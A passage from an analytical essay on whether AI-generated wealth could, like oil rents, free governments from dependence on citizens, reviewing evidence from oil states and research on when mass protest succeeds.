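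The mayors could not cancel elections, because the national government and courts would have stopped them. So the study shows how windfalls can make elections less competitive, but not whether a national government with a windfall would keep holding them.

### Countries that kept or lost control of the money

Norway is the standard example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. The Intelligence Curse describes it as a stable democracy since independence in 1905 that had an honest civil service long before it found oil. Norway has saved much of its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But oil provides only about 30% of the government's revenue. Norwegians still work and pay high taxes, so their government has always depended on them.

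Timor-Leste is a harder test. It became independent in 2002 as a poor country with little experience of self-government. Oil has made up an average of 40% of its GDP since 2001, and withdrawals from its petroleum fund covered about 85% of government spending between 2008 and 2022. It has nevertheless held competitive elections, and rival parties have handed over power peacefully several times. This is probably because the leaders of the independence movement believed in democracy, had broad popular support, and belonged to several parties, none of which could dominate the rest. Foreign governments and the United Nations also helped. Strong institutions cannot explain it, because Timor-Leste had to build them after it knew about the oil.

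Timor-Leste partly fills the gap left by Wiens and colleagues, whose highly dependent group contained no democracies. It shows that a government can run almost entirely on oil money and still leave office when it loses an election. But one small country that has held elections for less than 25 years does not show that this is likely, and its government still needs people to farm, teach and police the country.

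Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, attribute the weakening of Guyana's democracy to its parties and electoral system rather than to the oil it began producing in 2019. The two main parties draw on different ethnic groups, neither is strongly committed to democratic rules, and the electoral system gives the winner nearly everything. Oil makes winning more valuable, so I don't expect it to help, but Guyana's politics were bitter long before it produced any.

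Kuwait comes closest to a country where the state does not need its own citizens' work. Foreigners do much of the labor, and the government employs a large share of the citizens. Even so, for most of the period after 1963 Kuwait had an elected assembly that could override the ruler's veto and remove ministers. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait* records two long suspensions, from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992. Elections resumed about a year and a half after a US-led coalition drove out Iraq's army, so foreign protectors may have helped bring them back.

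Kuwait's assembly protected citizens' income by blocking cuts to public wages and subsidies, as FPRI's *Debt, Decree, and Development* (2025) explains, and its disputes with the government contributed to ten cabinet resignations and four elections between 2020 and 2024. MEED's *Kuwait navigates unchartered political territory* cites projections that public salaries could take up 75% of the budget within five years. In May 2024, the emir, Sheikh Mishal, dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the suspended articles included the one that forbade him to suspend the others.

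The assembly had not returned by the fall of 2026. In August, a decree also took away naturalized citizens' right to vote or stand for election, according to Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026) adds that the changes widen the grounds for revoking citizenship. The threat of losing citizenship is powerful where it brings a job and subsidies. In September, the country's highest court sentenced many former assembly members to prison, according to Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026).

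Kuwaitis therefore had real influence for decades without being essential workers, which counts against the idea that votes are worthless unless voters can also disrupt production by withholding their labor. But their votes protected their income only as long as the emir allowed the assembly to meet. Closing the assembly might have been riskier for him if Kuwaitis had produced most of what the country sold. Both earlier suspensions ended, and this one may too.

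Alaskans, whose right to vote is secure, have used it to defend their share of the state's oil money. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 1999, more than 80% of voters rejected a proposal to use some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget, and politicians left the dividend alone for years. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 payment. Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that residents had no automatic right to the money, because the legislature has to approve it each year.

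Voters then elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend. The legislature has still usually paid less than the old formula would give, because the same money has to fund schools and other services, and the state has no income tax. Voters thus kept a smaller payment. They may also have been divided, since many of those who wanted a larger check had children in those schools. And most Alaskans have jobs, so a smaller dividend hurts them less than it would hurt people with no other income.

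### Why AI could be worse than oil

The Intelligence Curse compares AI to oil because both need a lot of capital, are controlled by a few organizations, and bring in money without most people's help. It suggests watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia got about 75% of its revenue from oil. A government that received most of its money from AI companies would look more like Saudi Arabia than like today's democracies.

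Even Saudi Arabia is in some respects too hopeful a comparison, because oil supplies money but doesn't replace workers. Oil states still need teachers, engineers, police and soldiers, whether citizens or foreigners, and Iran's oil workers could still stop production in 1978–79. AI could both supply money and replace many of these workers.

Oil also runs out, and its price can collapse in a few months. Rulers who expect this have a reason to educate people and build other industries, and citizens seem to regain influence once production declines. AI has no reserves to exhaust, and if its revenue keeps growing, the kind of decline that Andersen and colleagues studied might never happen.

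Oil states also depend on foreigners, because they sell most of their oil abroad and several rely on a foreign army for protection. Buyers can impose sanctions and protectors can demand reforms, though protectors have often preferred a friendly ruler to an elected one. A large country that made and used its own AI would be less exposed to either kind of pressure.

The most serious problem is that every democracy in these studies still needed its people's labor. Norway needed taxpayers, and Timor-Leste needed teachers and police officers. The finding that oil does not bring down democracies therefore comes from states that still depended on their people in other ways. It cannot show that elections would survive if states no longer depended on their people at all.

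### Why AI could be better than oil

The comparison is too pessimistic in other ways. The strongest evidence of harm comes from countries that were autocracies when they got rich. Much of the income from AI will go to countries that already have established courts, rival parties and voters used to removing governments. These checks may be weaker than they look, but most oil states never had them.

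Income from AI is also less secure than income from an oil field. Companies have to keep buying chips and electricity to stay ahead of their rivals, and competition may push prices down until much of the benefit goes to customers. AI companies can also build their next data center in another country if a government treats them badly, while the owners of an oil field can't move the oil. Wiens and colleagues argue that rulers make binding promises to people who can move their wealth out of reach, because rulers need to persuade those people to stay and pay taxes. AI companies and their investors would have that kind of leverage.

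This would help preserve courts and property rights, which ordinary people also use. But owners might be satisfied with low taxes and reliable contracts, and not care whether anyone else can vote. Kuwait's merchants once had a say because the ruler needed their money, but most Kuwaitis had no say.

Very large revenues could also reduce what democracy costs the rich in taxes, as oil may have done in Latin America. If a small tax on AI companies could give everybody a comfortable income, the companies' owners would have less reason to fear poor voters. They would instead have to fear losing control of the companies, which might worry them more than taxes would.

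Ownership may matter as well. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little political damage until governments took it over from private companies. Ross also cites a study of five former Soviet republics, which found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Private companies own most advanced AI today, so the money it makes does not automatically go to whoever is in power. But if these companies became richer than the governments that tax them, they might buy the influence that oil gave to rulers.

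Private ownership also conflicts with the most common plan for supporting people without jobs, which is to tax AI companies and distribute the revenue. Supporting a whole population this way takes a great deal of money, and the more a government collects from these companies, the more its finances resemble those of a rentier state. Sending the money straight to citizens by a fixed rule would leave politicians less to hand out as favors, but a legislature can ignore the rule, as Alaska's has done with the one in place there since 1982.

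## What makes mass protest succeed

If a legislature cuts the income people live on, they can wait for the next election or protest. Mass protest is public action by large numbers of people who want to change a policy or a government. It includes marches, sit-ins and occupying public squares. Researchers usually study whole campaigns because a single march seldom decides the outcome. *Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* (Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,452 movements between 1789 and 2019. Many campaigns combine marches with strikes and boycotts, so it is often hard to tell which tactic worked.

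### Four ways to put pressure on a government

Protesters can disrupt the economy by stopping work, trade or transport. Walking out of their own jobs does less damage if machines can do the work, but they can also disrupt work that isn't their own. In the late 1990s, Argentines who had lost their jobs blocked highways, and the government gave many of them places on temporary work programs. People can hold a blockade even if no employer needs their labor, as long as they can reach the road and stay there.

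Protest also indicates how many people object and how strongly. Facing riot police every night for a week suggests more commitment than signing a petition, which takes little effort. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, quoted by Commons Library, says a large crowd is usually "the tip of the iceberg", with much broader support behind it.

Other citizens learn from the crowd too, which is why protests can grow suddenly. Suppose one person in a group of 100 will protest whatever happens, another will join once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on. All 100 end up protesting. But if the person who was waiting for one protester decides to wait for two, the first protester stays alone, even though nobody else has changed their mind. The economist Timur Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise.

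People can protest without having jobs, but the government must have a reason to care about their message. In Hong Kong in 2019, huge crowds forced the government to withdraw a bill allowing extradition to mainland China. Pro-democracy candidates then won 81% of the seats in local elections (Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen, *The Pillars of Protest*, 2024). Beijing imposed a national security law the next year, and by May 2022 police had arrested more than 10,000 people for protest-related offenses. China's leaders had seen the crowds and the election results, but they could ignore both without serious consequences.

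A protest may also split the elite, when ministers, business owners or commanders abandon a ruler they expect to fall. Some do it to save their careers. Albania's Communist leader, Ramiz Alia, called elections in 1991 as dissent grew, and won them against a weak opposition. Others do it because they are losing money. White business owners in South Africa began to support the movement against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions, so that split depended partly on Black South Africans' work and spending.

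In democracies, protest can change votes by persuading people or by getting supporters to the polls. Politicians who expect this may change their policies before the election.

| Route | What puts pressure on the government | Whether protesters must be useful workers |
|---|---|---|
| Economic disruption | Lost output and trade | Yes, if they stop their own work; no, if they block other people's |
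| Information | Evidence of how many people object | No, but the government needs a reason to care |
| Elite splits | Supporters who change sides | Only if those supporters change sides over lost profits |
| Changed votes | The risk of losing an election | No, but elections have to decide who governs |

### Unarmed campaigns and armed ones

Much of the debate about whether protest works goes back to Stephan and Chenoweth, who compared violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Their data cover 323 campaigns, nearly all of which wanted to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or create a new state. The nonviolent ones were almost twice as likely to succeed. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, later extended the count to 2019. By then, 565 campaigns had begun and ended:

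| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

A campaign counts as a success here if it brought down the government or won independence for the territory within a year of the campaign's peak, regardless of what happened afterward. Egypt's 2011 uprising counts because it removed President Hosni Mubarak, even though the country became less democratic after a 2013 coup than it had been under him.

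Chenoweth argues that unarmed campaigns attract more people, and more kinds of people, because joining one is less dangerous and requires no training. A bigger and more varied crowd is more likely to include friends and relatives of the people who keep the government running.

The statistical evidence that nonviolence helps protest succeed is weaker than its fame suggests. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) reran the eight models behind the original finding, and in three of them nonviolence had no statistically significant effect of its own. Those three models adjust for the number of participants, so they may hide some of the benefit of nonviolence, which is supposed to work partly by attracting participants.

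Missing cases are a more serious problem. Historians record an armed revolt that fails after thousands of deaths, but a peaceful campaign that fizzles out may leave little trace. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq listed 13 South American campaigns that he thought were missing from the data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that some cases were missing but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria. In Dworschak's simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main finding. The original data therefore cannot settle whether violent or nonviolent campaigns work better.

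Even if nonviolence does have an advantage, that doesn't show which of the four routes the successful campaigns took, because a protest large enough to frighten a ruler's allies usually also leaves a lot of work undone.

### The 3.5% rule

The same research produced a rule, popular among activists, that no government has withstood a challenge by 3.5% of its population at the peak of a campaign. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people. Harvard Kennedy School puts attendance at the "No Kings" protests against President Trump in June 2025 at 2 to 4.8 million, or at most about 1.4% of the population.

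Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the 3.5% rule a tendency rather than a law. Bahrain's uprising of 2011–14 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%. High participation may also be partly a result of a movement's prospects, since many people join only when it looks likely to win.

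Most of the protests behind the 3.5% rule took place in economies that ran on human labor, so the rule may be less encouraging for people without jobs than it seems. It counts a retired person and a dockworker equally, but when 3.5% of a population protested in those economies, shops closed and factories ran short of staff. In an automated economy, a protest of the same size would show as much anger but cause much less disruption, and there is no past campaign from which to judge how well it would work.

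### Why protest succeeds less often than it used to

Protest became more common but less successful in the 2010s. In that decade, activists launched 96 nonviolent campaigns with goals such as removing a government, compared with 60 in the decade before. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* reports that 65% of such campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but less than 34% have since 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at 8%. Harvard's Ash Center reports on its *Nonviolent Action Lab* page that about 90% of movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010.

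Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Organizers came to rely on marches, which are easy to arrange online, and neglected general strikes. More than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s also had a violent fringe, up from about a third, which gives governments an excuse to crack down.

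Organizing online also makes people easier for the authorities to find. In Nicholasen's interview *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth described a fake Facebook event that Sudan's security services allegedly created in 2011. About 17,000 people signed up for what they thought was an uprising, and police arrested some who came and used their passwords to trace others.

In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) tested the decline more formally and over a longer period. For every undemocratic country in each year from 1900 to 2019, they estimated how much a mass campaign for democracy changed the chance of a democratic transition. They counted campaigns with at least 1,000 participants and included the two years after each one ended. Their model allowed the effect of protest to change over time, whereas earlier studies had mostly assumed it was constant.

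Campaigns made a transition more likely from the early 1980s until the mid-2010s, but had no detectable effect before or after. The effect peaked just before 2000, and this peak would have been noticeably flatter only if more than 20 of the successful campaigns had failed. The later decline is less certain, because about ten more successes after 2010 would have made it much smaller.

Protest used to be better at removing rulers than at creating democracies. For most of the 20th century, a mass campaign made an autocrat more likely to lose office, even if another autocrat took over. That effect also disappeared around 2010.

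The 2026 study disputes most of Chenoweth's explanation. Campaigns grew larger after 2010 by its measure, and more of them had coordinated leadership. Part of the disagreement may arise because Chenoweth measures size as a share of a country's population, while the newer study sorts head counts into broad brackets. Physical repression does not explain the decline either, since governments facing campaigns were on average less violent in the 2010s than in the 1980s. Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues suspect that elites have less reason to give way. When the Cold War ended, the United States became more willing to abandon friendly dictators, and some lenders demanded political reform. More recently, rulers under pressure have been able to turn to China. The researchers present this explanation as plausible but do not test it.

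Automation explains little of either the rise or the fall in the success of mass protest. Governments needed workers throughout the 20th century, yet before the 1980s mass campaigns seldom led to democracy. They still needed workers in the 2010s, when protest became less effective. Protesters can therefore fail even when the government depends on their labor, but it is harder to tell whether they can succeed when it doesn't.

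### Movements led by workers

The most effective protesters may be those whose work matters. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that, in Chenoweth's research, boycotts and strikes often weaken a regime more than massive demonstrations do. In February 2020, for example, Hong Kong hospital workers went on strike because the government would not close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus. The government soon closed all but three of the crossings.

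The most direct evidence comes from Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*. They recorded which social group dominated each major protest movement between 1900 and 2006, then compared what happened to democracy afterward. Democracy was more likely to follow movements dominated by industrial workers than other movements or no mass movement. The evidence for the urban middle classes was weaker, and movements dominated by peasants rarely brought democratic reform.

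*Who Revolt?*, a working-paper version of the study with data to 2012, includes tests for problems such as the possibility that workers protested in countries that were about to become democratic anyway. The link between industrial workers and democracy held up particularly well in these tests, and it was stronger in urban societies than in rural ones.

These results suggest a pessimistic argument about AI. Workers' movements succeed because governments need the workers' labor. Automation removes that need, so the kind of movement with the best record loses its advantage, and future protesters are left in the position of peasants. Jacobin's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) asked a similar question about the shrinking of the industrial working class.

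### Whether workers won because they were needed or because they were organized

This argument is weakest in its explanation of why workers' movements succeed. Industrial workers lived close together in cities, saw one another every day, and often belonged to unions with money, experienced leaders and links to political parties. These conditions make protests easier to organize and sustain. Industrial workers also tended to protest peacefully. *The Pillars of Protest* reports that 69% of movements dominated by industrial workers used nonviolent methods, compared with 25% of those led by peasants.

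Comparing workers with peasants cannot settle the matter, because peasants lacked both advantages. Many grew food mainly for themselves, so the government lost little if they rebelled, and they lived too far apart to organize easily. Students are more informative because they have a workforce's ability to organize without its economic importance:

| Group | Whether the government needs its work | Whether it can easily organize | Record in protest movements |
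|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial workers | Yes | Yes | Strongest link to democracy |
| Peasants farming for themselves | Very little | No | Rarely led to democracy |
| Students | Very little, while they study | Yes | More likely to succeed than other movements |
| People without jobs in an automated economy | No | Unknown | None yet |

The political scientist Sirianne Dahlum found that student movements succeed more often than others, apparently because they are more likely to be nonviolent. In 2024, a student-led movement drove out Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. Both count against the idea that protesters must be economically useful. But students have unusual protection, because many have parents in the elite and governments expect to need their skills later. If AI made graduates unnecessary, students might lose some of that protection and have fewer campuses on which to organize.

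Evidence on trade unions supports both explanations. Butcher, Gray and Mitchell (2017) found in *Striking it Free?* that when national trade unions took part, campaigns were more likely to succeed in the short term, less likely to fail, and more likely to be followed by democracy. Larger campaigns also had more short-term success, but size had no robust link to avoiding failure or to later democracy.

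Butcher and his coauthors argue that unions help win concessions because they bring together people on whom the state partly depends. They add that unions combine strong local branches with a national structure, which helps a campaign survive setbacks. If this is right, automation would remove the state's dependence on union members but might leave the unions' structure intact. A national organization of people without jobs could then be hard to suppress, but the state could easily ignore its demands.

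Tunisia and Egypt in 2011 show how much organization can matter. Tunisian trade unions coordinated protests on successive days, in many places and in different parts of the economy. Egyptian activists relied more on Friday prayers to assemble large crowds, which soon dispersed. *The Pillars of Protest* cites research that attributes Tunisia's greater success largely to this difference. Tunisia's democracy lasted about ten years, until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021. The comparison does not isolate the effect of organization, because unions that can coordinate protests across several industries can also shut those industries down.

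The explanation based on organization is more hopeful only if people can organize without a workplace. Unions collect dues from wages and recruit people at work, so they may disappear along with the jobs. Some of Argentina's road blockades began in towns where the state oil company had laid off much of its workforce, and the organizers could draw on what they had learned in their unions. People who had never had a job would lack that experience.

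Churches, tenants' associations and neighborhood groups do not depend on employment. *The Pillars of Protest* also cites a finding that durable civil society organizations help democracy take hold, particularly if they are not built to compete for power. Movements that draw on many social groups are more likely to succeed, and size appears to matter less once researchers account for this variety. Factories and offices have been one of the main places where people from different neighborhoods and religions meet, so creating other places for them to meet would take deliberate effort.

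Workers probably benefited both from being needed and from being organized. Organization alone is unlikely to have changed South African employers' minds, but students have won without being economically important, so economic importance is not essential. How much protest would weaken under full automation depends on the size of each effect, which existing studies do not measure separately. A useful test would compare campaigns in which unions went on strike with campaigns in which the same unions only marched.

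### Protests that changed votes

In democracies, protesters can win without making anyone fear a work stoppage. It is hard to prove that a protest made the difference, because the anger that draws people to it also changes how people vote. Some researchers get around this by using rain, which keeps people away from a demonstration but is unlikely to affect an election many months later in any other way.

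*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) uses rainfall to estimate the effects of rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on April 15, 2009. It compares places where rain was equally likely at that time of year but fell on only some of them that day. Where it stayed dry, rallies were larger and the local movement was stronger afterward. Republicans won more votes there in the 2010 midterms, and members of Congress from those areas voted more conservatively. Each additional protester brought Republicans well over one additional vote.

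The Tea Party rallies took place on a Wednesday, so some people may have missed work, but nobody was trying to shut down production. The rallies seem to have worked by changing people's opinions and helping activists find one another, which suggests that a movement can build an organization outside the workplace. The Tea Party also had wealthy donors and a friendly television network. A movement of poor people without either might gain less from a well-attended rally.

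*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) stud ​ies a group with far less power, Black Americans in the 1960s. They made up only about a tenth of the population, so they needed to persuade white voters and politicians. Using data on Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972, Wasow found that nonviolent protest led newspapers and members of Congress to pay more attention to civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. The Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests.

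Violent protest had the opposite effect. After the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968, rain reduced the violence in some places but not in others. Using this difference, Wasow estimated that violent protests moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for gains from nonviolent protest, which comes from comparing counties that may have differed in other ways.

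Both studies suggest that protesters could still change votes under full automation, as long as elections decided who governed and news of the protests reached other voters. People who can no longer strike would have few ways left to disrupt the economy. Blocking roads and ports would be one of them, but Wasow's results suggest that a blockade that turned violent could drive away the voters they were trying to persuade.

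## Protest against governments that do not need taxpayers

Where elections do not decide who governs, protesters have to put pressure on the ruler directly. This is hard in oil-funded autocracies, where the ruler can do without their taxes. A movement has to get started, survive police attacks, and win concessions from the government. Oil money may help the ruler at each stage, and the effects multiply. If it halved a movement's chances at all three stages, it would cut the overall chance of success by seven-eighths.

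### Whether protest starts

Between 1945 and 2013, people in autocracies launched 142 major nonviolent campaigns, counting those that began in the same country and year as one. Each involved at least 1,000 people who wanted a new government or independence. In an average year, a new campaign began in about one autocracy in 50.

Means and medians lead to opposite conclusions about whether oil prevents protest. Mean oil and gas income was $973 per person in years when no campaign began and $174 in years when one did, which suggests that oil prevents protest. The medians were $0.38 and $14, respectively, which suggests the opposite. The means are misleading because a few small, very rich Gulf states had almost no campaigns.

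A statistical model can capture both patterns if it allows the effect of oil to change direction. The table compares the odds of a new campaign with those in an autocracy that has no oil or gas income, using the coefficients of two such models:

| Oil and gas income per person | Odds before adjusting for other differences | Odds after adjusting for national income, population and other differences |
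|---|---|---|
| $7 | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| $100 | 2.6 times | 0.9 times |
| $1,000 | 1.3 times | 0.3 times |
| $10,000 | 0.3 times | 0.06 times |

Very large oil incomes are associated with far fewer campaigns in both models. The evidence that a little oil encourages campaigns is weaker, since the small rise after adjustment could be due to chance.

The adjusted figures may exaggerate how much oil deters protest, because they compare an oil state with an equally rich country that has no oil. Without oil, Kuwait would probably be much poorer, and poorer autocracies have had fewer of these campaigns. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) criticizes research on schools and health in oil states for making the same kind of comparison.

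A rich ruler can pay for both subsidies and police, so people may not start a campaign they expect to lose. Peaceful protesters may also have less to gain than armed rebels. A small armed group that captures an oilfield can keep the revenue, but the leaders of a peaceful movement need so many supporters that they would struggle to keep the money for themselves.

*Buying Quiescence* (2023) covers 153 autocracies between 1971 and 2016 and finds no link between their reliance on oil, gas or minerals and mass protest for democracy.

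A country's reliance on oil is different from its oil income per person. Suppose one country earns $200 per person from oil out of a total of $500, and another earns $8,000 out of $40,000. The first relies on oil for 40% of its income and the second for only 20%, but the second has 40 times as much oil money to spend on each citizen. The study also used ratings of how large and frequent protests for democracy were, which can include protests that began years earlier or never aimed to topple anyone. Finally, a test for a steady rise or fall can miss a relationship that changes direction. Even in the data on the 142 campaigns, oil income had no significant link with protest until the model allowed for such a change.

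Mineral wealth seems to increase protest in Africa. *Mineral Wealth and Protest in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2016) finds this in records of protests in 39 countries between 1990 and 2006. *Concession Stands* finds that the probability of protests or riots roughly doubles once mining starts, while rebel activity does not increase. People may protest because a mine has polluted their river or hired outsiders, without wanting a new government. Such protests are far more common than attempts to overthrow a ruler, so a country can have many of them without any such attempt.

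People who live near a mine may have some leverage even if it employs none of them, because the company cannot move the ore and may depend on a single road.

Changes within countries suggest that oil holds back some protest for democracy. Andersen and colleagues found that such protests increased in countries with declining oil production. The increase began around when production peaked and continued for six or seven years, although subsidy cuts may have provoked some of it.

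### Cheap fuel and the Algerian protests of 2019

If low taxes and cheap fuel keep people quiet, reminding them of these benefits should make them less willing to protest. Researchers had a chance to test this in Algeria during an uprising. When protests spread there from Tunisia in 2011, the government spent more on food subsidies, which appeared to keep the protests from growing. By 2019, it had less money to spare. The population had grown while oil production stayed flat, and the oil price needed to balance the budget had risen from under $80 a barrel to more than $120 in about ten years. When the ailing president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, sought a fifth term, huge crowds marched against him. The movement, known as the Hirak, protested every Friday until the coronavirus pandemic.

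For *Taxes in the Time of Revolution* (2022), Kubinec and Milner recruited 5,968 Algerians through Facebook between April and July 2019. They asked participants how much they had spent on gasoline, taxis or taxed goods, then told some of them what they would have paid in Tunisia, a democracy with little oil. Someone who had spent 100 dinars on gasoline was told it would have cost about 200 dinars there. Other participants read that oil's share of government revenue had risen from 34% to 40%.

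People who received any of this information rated the government's performance about 0.3 to 0.5 points higher on a ten-point scale. On average, they were no less willing to join a protest, but the effect differed by wealth. The richest participants became less willing to protest, by nearly two points in some comparisons, while the poorest became more willing. Kubinec and Milner suggest that poorer Algerians saw the system as favoring the rich. Cheap gasoline, for example, gives the most benefit to people who drive a lot.

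The comparison by wealth was not in the plan the researchers registered before the study, so others should repeat it before anyone relies on it. The survey also measured what people said they would do, not what they did. All the participants already had cheap fuel, so the experiment tested the effect of learning how generous the government was rather than the effect of the subsidies themselves.

If the division is real, how a government distributes its revenue may matter as much as how much it distributes. A state that passed on AI profits through lower taxes on property or investments could anger people who own neither. Equal payments to everyone would probably cause less resentment, although people might still object to having no say in their size.

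Subsidies and low taxes did not prevent the Hirak, one of the largest protest movements in Algeria's history. The movement forced Bouteflika from office, but in December 2019 another insider, Abdelmadjid Tebboune, won the presidency, and the military and its allies kept their power.

### Whether protest survives repression

Repression can end a protest or make it grow. In early 2011, police in Tunisia and Egypt killed protesters, the crowds grew, and both presidents lost power within weeks. In Bahrain, the government cleared the main protest camp by force and the monarchy survived, although a larger share of the population had joined the uprising than had joined most successful campaigns.

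Girod, Stewart and Walters (2018), in *Mass protests and the resource curse*, argue that such differences depend partly on where a government gets its money. Their data on mass protests between 1945 and 2006 support the idea that repression works better in oil-rich autocracies. These governments can better handle criticism at home and abroad, so they can keep using force. People who see this tend to go home, but they may fight back against a ruler who looks likely to run out of money or allies. In the leverage condition, oil lowers R, the cost of suppressing a refusal.

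Bahrain also shows that money alone may fail to keep people off the streets. The uprising there began three days after the king ordered a payment of 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, to every family. In March, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces, and Bahrain's Gulf neighbors promised it $10 billion.

Oil is only one possible reason for the Bahraini monarchy's survival. The ruling family is Sunni, most citizens are Shia, and the security forces were overwhelmingly Sunni, so the police and soldiers had fewer ties to the protesters than those in Tunisia did. Bahrain also hosts a major American naval base, which gave Washington a reason to be cautious. Foreign troops and money may have mattered more than Bahrain's own oil, which is modest by Gulf standards.

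*Oil curse or monarchical exceptionalism?* (Menaldo, 2016) considers whether oil or monarchy better explains which rulers survived the protests of 2011. The kings of Jordan and Morocco kept their thrones with very little oil, though Morocco's king introduced major reforms. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi had plenty of oil but was not a monarch, and he lost power, although NATO air strikes helped the rebels. Saudi Arabia had both oil and a king. It also announced more than $100 billion in new spending in February and March 2011, so its calm could be due to the monarchy, the money or the police.

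Kirisci and Demirhan (2019), in *Resource Wealth as Leverage*, provide broader evidence than these few cases. Across many countries, they find that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to fail in states with more natural resources, especially oil. They suggest that resource wealth helps a government neutralize support the movement might otherwise get from groups at home and abroad. A business owner who depends on state contracts has a reason not to fund the opposition, and a foreign government that buys the country's oil may not want to upset its supplier.

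Comparing only the campaigns that took place could understate how much oil money reduces protesters' chances of success. Oil money may discourage people from starting hopeless campaigns, so the ones that do start in oil states would have better prospects than average. But it could instead deter cautious organizers and leave only desperate ones, whose campaigns would have failed in many other countries too.

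A government without oil can have these advantages too. *The Price of Silence*, a preprint on protest in autocracies, argues that rulers with more money can pay for public services as well as soldiers and police, which gives citizens more to lose by protesting. If the source of the money does not matter, a government rich from AI could do the same.

### What an organized threat can win

Eibl and Hertog begin by comparing how people fared in Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, the number of children who died young fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand, and the president's small circle controlled the oil money.

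This comparison is somewhat unfair to Equatorial Guinea, because it had little oil income before the mid-1990s, whereas Oman began exporting oil in 1967. But Oman did not immediately spend its oil money on ordinary people. Sultan Said, who ruled until 1970, stalled the few health and education projects he had begun. His 1968 budget allocated 75% of spending to defense, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools would encourage revolt and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

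Rebels in the southern region of Dhofar had been fighting the sultan of Oman since 1965. In 1968, they became an openly Marxist movement that wanted to liberate the whole country, and a second group soon began organizing in the north. The rebels complained that Oman remained poor despite its oil while its neighbors were getting richer. After the northern group attacked army positions in 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British help.

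Qaboos and the British believed that development would prevent a revolution. Oman had 750 schoolchildren in June 1970 and 10,000 by the end of the year. From 1970 to 1973, the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Government spending more than doubled by 1971, and oil revenue still covered it. Qaboos also kept building up the army, which received 45% of a much larger budget in 1975. By 1976, his forces had defeated the rebels in Dhofar.

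British advisers strongly influenced Oman, and Qaboos may have had personal reasons to distance himself from his father. Eibl and Hertog therefore tested the explanation on a worldwide sample. They looked for mass movements that sought fundamental political change outside elections and posed a substantial threat to the government. For each country where such a movement appeared, they used countries without one to estimate how schooling and health would otherwise have developed over the next 15 years.

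They distinguished movements that wanted to take over the central government from those that wanted independence or autonomy for a region:

| Type of country | Threat to take over the central government | Separatist threat |
|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich | Education and health mostly improved | No consistent change |
| Oil-poor | No consistent change | Education and health mostly worsened |

In oil-rich countries where a movement threatened to take central power, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher than in comparable oil states without such a threat. Access to health care and good basic education also became more equal, but the results for primary school enrollment were unclear. The pattern broadly held under a second statistical method and in tests that left out the Middle East and North Africa.

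A movement that wants to govern the whole country competes with the ruler for supporters, who may stay loyal if they get schools and clinics. Separatists are harder to win over with better services, and the government can often fight them in a single region. Rulers can deal with rivals inside the elite by sharing money with them, which doesn't require spending on public services. This fits Equatorial Guinea, whose president has faced coup plots and separatists on the island of Bioko but no nationwide mass movement like Oman's.

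Oil revenue makes it cheaper for a ruler to concede. A poor government that wants more schools has to raise taxes or spend less on its army, but Sultan Qaboos of Oman could expand both without taxing anyone. Oil revenue also makes suppression cheaper, so its overall effect on protesters' leverage depends on which cost falls more. In practice, rulers used both concessions and suppression, and repression increased in both oil-rich and oil-poor countries after these movements appeared.

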